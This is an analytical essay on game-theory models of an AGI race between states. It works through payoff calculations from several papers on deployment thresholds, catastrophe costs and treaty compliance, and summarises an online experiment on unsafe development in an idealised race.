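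Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI has an 80% chance of working safely, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Each state therefore prefers leading to following by 70, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D is 10,000, the expected payoffs fall to −1,930 and −2,000, but the difference is still 70.

In this example a state deploys once V passes 12.5, but its expected payoff is negative until V reaches 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region." It grows with D because a worse catastrophe raises the upper limit (to 2,512.5 if D is 10,000) but not the lower one.

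If a state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, D affects the comparison again and gives the state a reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%. Following now carries an expected loss of 300 from ruin, so the margin in favour of leading rises from 70 to 170, or to 1,070 if D is 10,000. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If both states reason this way, the one that fears catastrophe most may be the keenest to race. A state that put its own chance at 70% and its rival's at 80% would instead prefer to follow, by a margin of 40.

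### Does holding back make anyone safer?

Tan's follower faces the full risk of ruin because the comparison takes for granted that someone deploys now. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if we wait, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both states get 0. With S at 0, waiting is worth −r · (1 − π) · D, and we should deploy only if

V > (I + (1 − r) · (1 − π) · D) / π

When r is 1, D disappears and the threshold is 12.5, as in Tan's model. When r is 0, the threshold is 262.5. For any r in between, a larger D raises the threshold. With V at 100, deploying is right only if the chance that the rival would deploy anyway is above 65% when D is 1,000, and above 96.5% when D is 10,000. A worse catastrophe therefore slows the race, unless a state is certain that its restraint would make no difference.

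Tan makes a similar point by contrasting AGI with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, he writes, a state that waits survives, so the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost of war. This is the case where r is 0. He attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They model states that can still decide whether to start a race, while in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default.

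Roussel and colleagues' figures fall in between. When the states are equal and luck plays little part, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race, about 12.3% if one pauses and zero if both pause. Pausing alone removes less than a fifth of the risk because the racing state usually wins, so a state should pause alone only if C is at least 8.9. If a racing state always beat a paused one, the risk would still be 15% when one state paused. C would then cancel out, as D does for Tan, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause alone. But a joint pause would still be an equilibrium for C above about 2.3, since it removes the whole risk. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither state deploys.

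Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that restraint changes what the rival does. A state that races convinces others that they must race too, while one that holds back can offer agreements or threaten sabotage. In 2025 they thought that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. As they partly acknowledge, their payoff matrix can't represent a state's influence on its rival, because in a game of simultaneous moves neither player's choice affects the other's.

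The disagreement is therefore more about how the rival will behave than about how bad a catastrophe would be, and the rival's behaviour can change as the technology advances. Tan himself expects inspections to reduce the pressure to race while neither state is close to AGI. A leader who knows that the rival can't deploy for years can take the time to make its system safe, much as the government could wait to learn what Hells Canyon was worth because it controlled the licence. Near the end of the race, the same inspections might speed it up, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

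### When defeat counts as extinction

Many arguments for racing treat conquest by a rival and the end of humanity as equally bad. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds, because doing so halves the risk of the worst outcome.

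Suppose instead that dominance costs 1 and loss of control costs E, that China would also lose control 10% of the time, and that all other outcomes are worth 0. Then

building: −0.1 · E

holding back: −0.2 · (0.1 · E + 0.9 · 1) = −0.02 · E − 0.18

Holding back is better if E is above 2.25. A government that considers extinction three times as bad as foreign rule should therefore not build, even though the probabilities have not changed. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton, the physicist with the three-in-a-million limit, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. They call this position extreme, but in this example holding back is also better for governments with less extreme views.

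The shortcut also appears in Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of devices that would let countries verify how others use their AI chips. They ask when a state would keep to a treaty on AI development. The treaty is worth 1 and winning a race 1.5, while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If a state cheats, a race follows, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Let w be the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the treaty is better if

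0.9 · w · 1.5 < 1

which means that w must be below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that verification could expose cheating fast enough to keep w under this limit.

They list the equal utilities of defeat and catastrophe among their model's most important limitations, since a state would probably prefer conquest by people to destruction by AI. They expect that correcting this would make cheating somewhat more tempting, but the effect depends on which utility we change. Raising the utility of defeat from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit on w from 74% to 61%, because a cheater who loses the race has less to fear. If we instead leave defeat at 0 and lower the utility of catastrophe to −1, the limit rises to 81%. When the utility of catastrophe is below −3.5, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a state that is sure to win.

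Both corrections rank catastrophe below defeat, but they change the advice in opposite directions. The first also narrows the gap in utility between defeat and the treaty, which the second leaves unchanged. Because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, an analyst can fix two of the four outcomes' utilities by convention but must justify the other two, since the ranking doesn't determine them.

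Tan distinguishes defeat from ruin in his formulas, where a follower gets 0 if the AGI works and −D if it doesn't. But in his prose, he describes nations as preferring a slim chance of survival to the "certain doom of the follower." If defeat were as bad as ruin, the follower would get −D either way. Leading would then avoid that loss whenever the AGI worked, and a larger D would speed up the race.

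### A private penalty

Tan proposes two remedies, both of which change the payoffs. One is a penalty that only the leader pays, so it can't cancel out. In the example with D at 1,000, a penalty of 2,000 would raise the threshold for deployment from 12.5 to 512.5, the threshold a planner would choose after counting both states' losses. The leader would have to put up the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that no state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

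His other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower received about 49% of the value, the threshold would also be 512.5, and with an equal split neither state would gain anything by going first. Sharing depends on a promise from a state that, by assumption, has just become strong enough to ignore everyone else.

An online experiment gives some idea of how people respond to a private penalty in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

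| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

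Every group had a strong incentive to cheat a little. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always play safe earn 59 each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns about 110, with at most a 10% risk of losing it.

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its difference from the other two was only just statistically significant. A test of willingness to gamble, taken before the race, didn't predict who would choose the unsafe option.

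The rival's behaviour was a much stronger predictor. The odds that a participant would play unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this exploratory analysis doesn't isolate cause and effect, because both players' moves depend on everything that happened before.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This estimate was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe.

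The setback fell only on the winner, so the experiment can't show whether people ignore a catastrophe that everyone would share. It is relevant to Tan's penalty, which is private in the same way. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, although how people play for a £2 prize is a poor guide to what governments would do. Players responded strongly to their rival's last move, which fits a trust dilemma better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the rival's choice shouldn't matter.

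In a 2014 interview with io9, Armstrong said that game theory's main contribution to reducing such risks is to identify "areas where game theory should not be allowed to be valid." If a model shows that idealized players in a competition would reach a terrible result, he took this as a reason to change the terms of the competition, for example by an international agreement. He gave the analogy of mugging, where some model probably has an equilibrium in which almost everyone is a mugger and the police can't cope. He thought people should use that model to ask what keeps real societies away from the equilibrium and then try to preserve it, not to predict a future full of muggers. The safeguard might be social norms, the expectation that the police would respond, or something the model leaves out.
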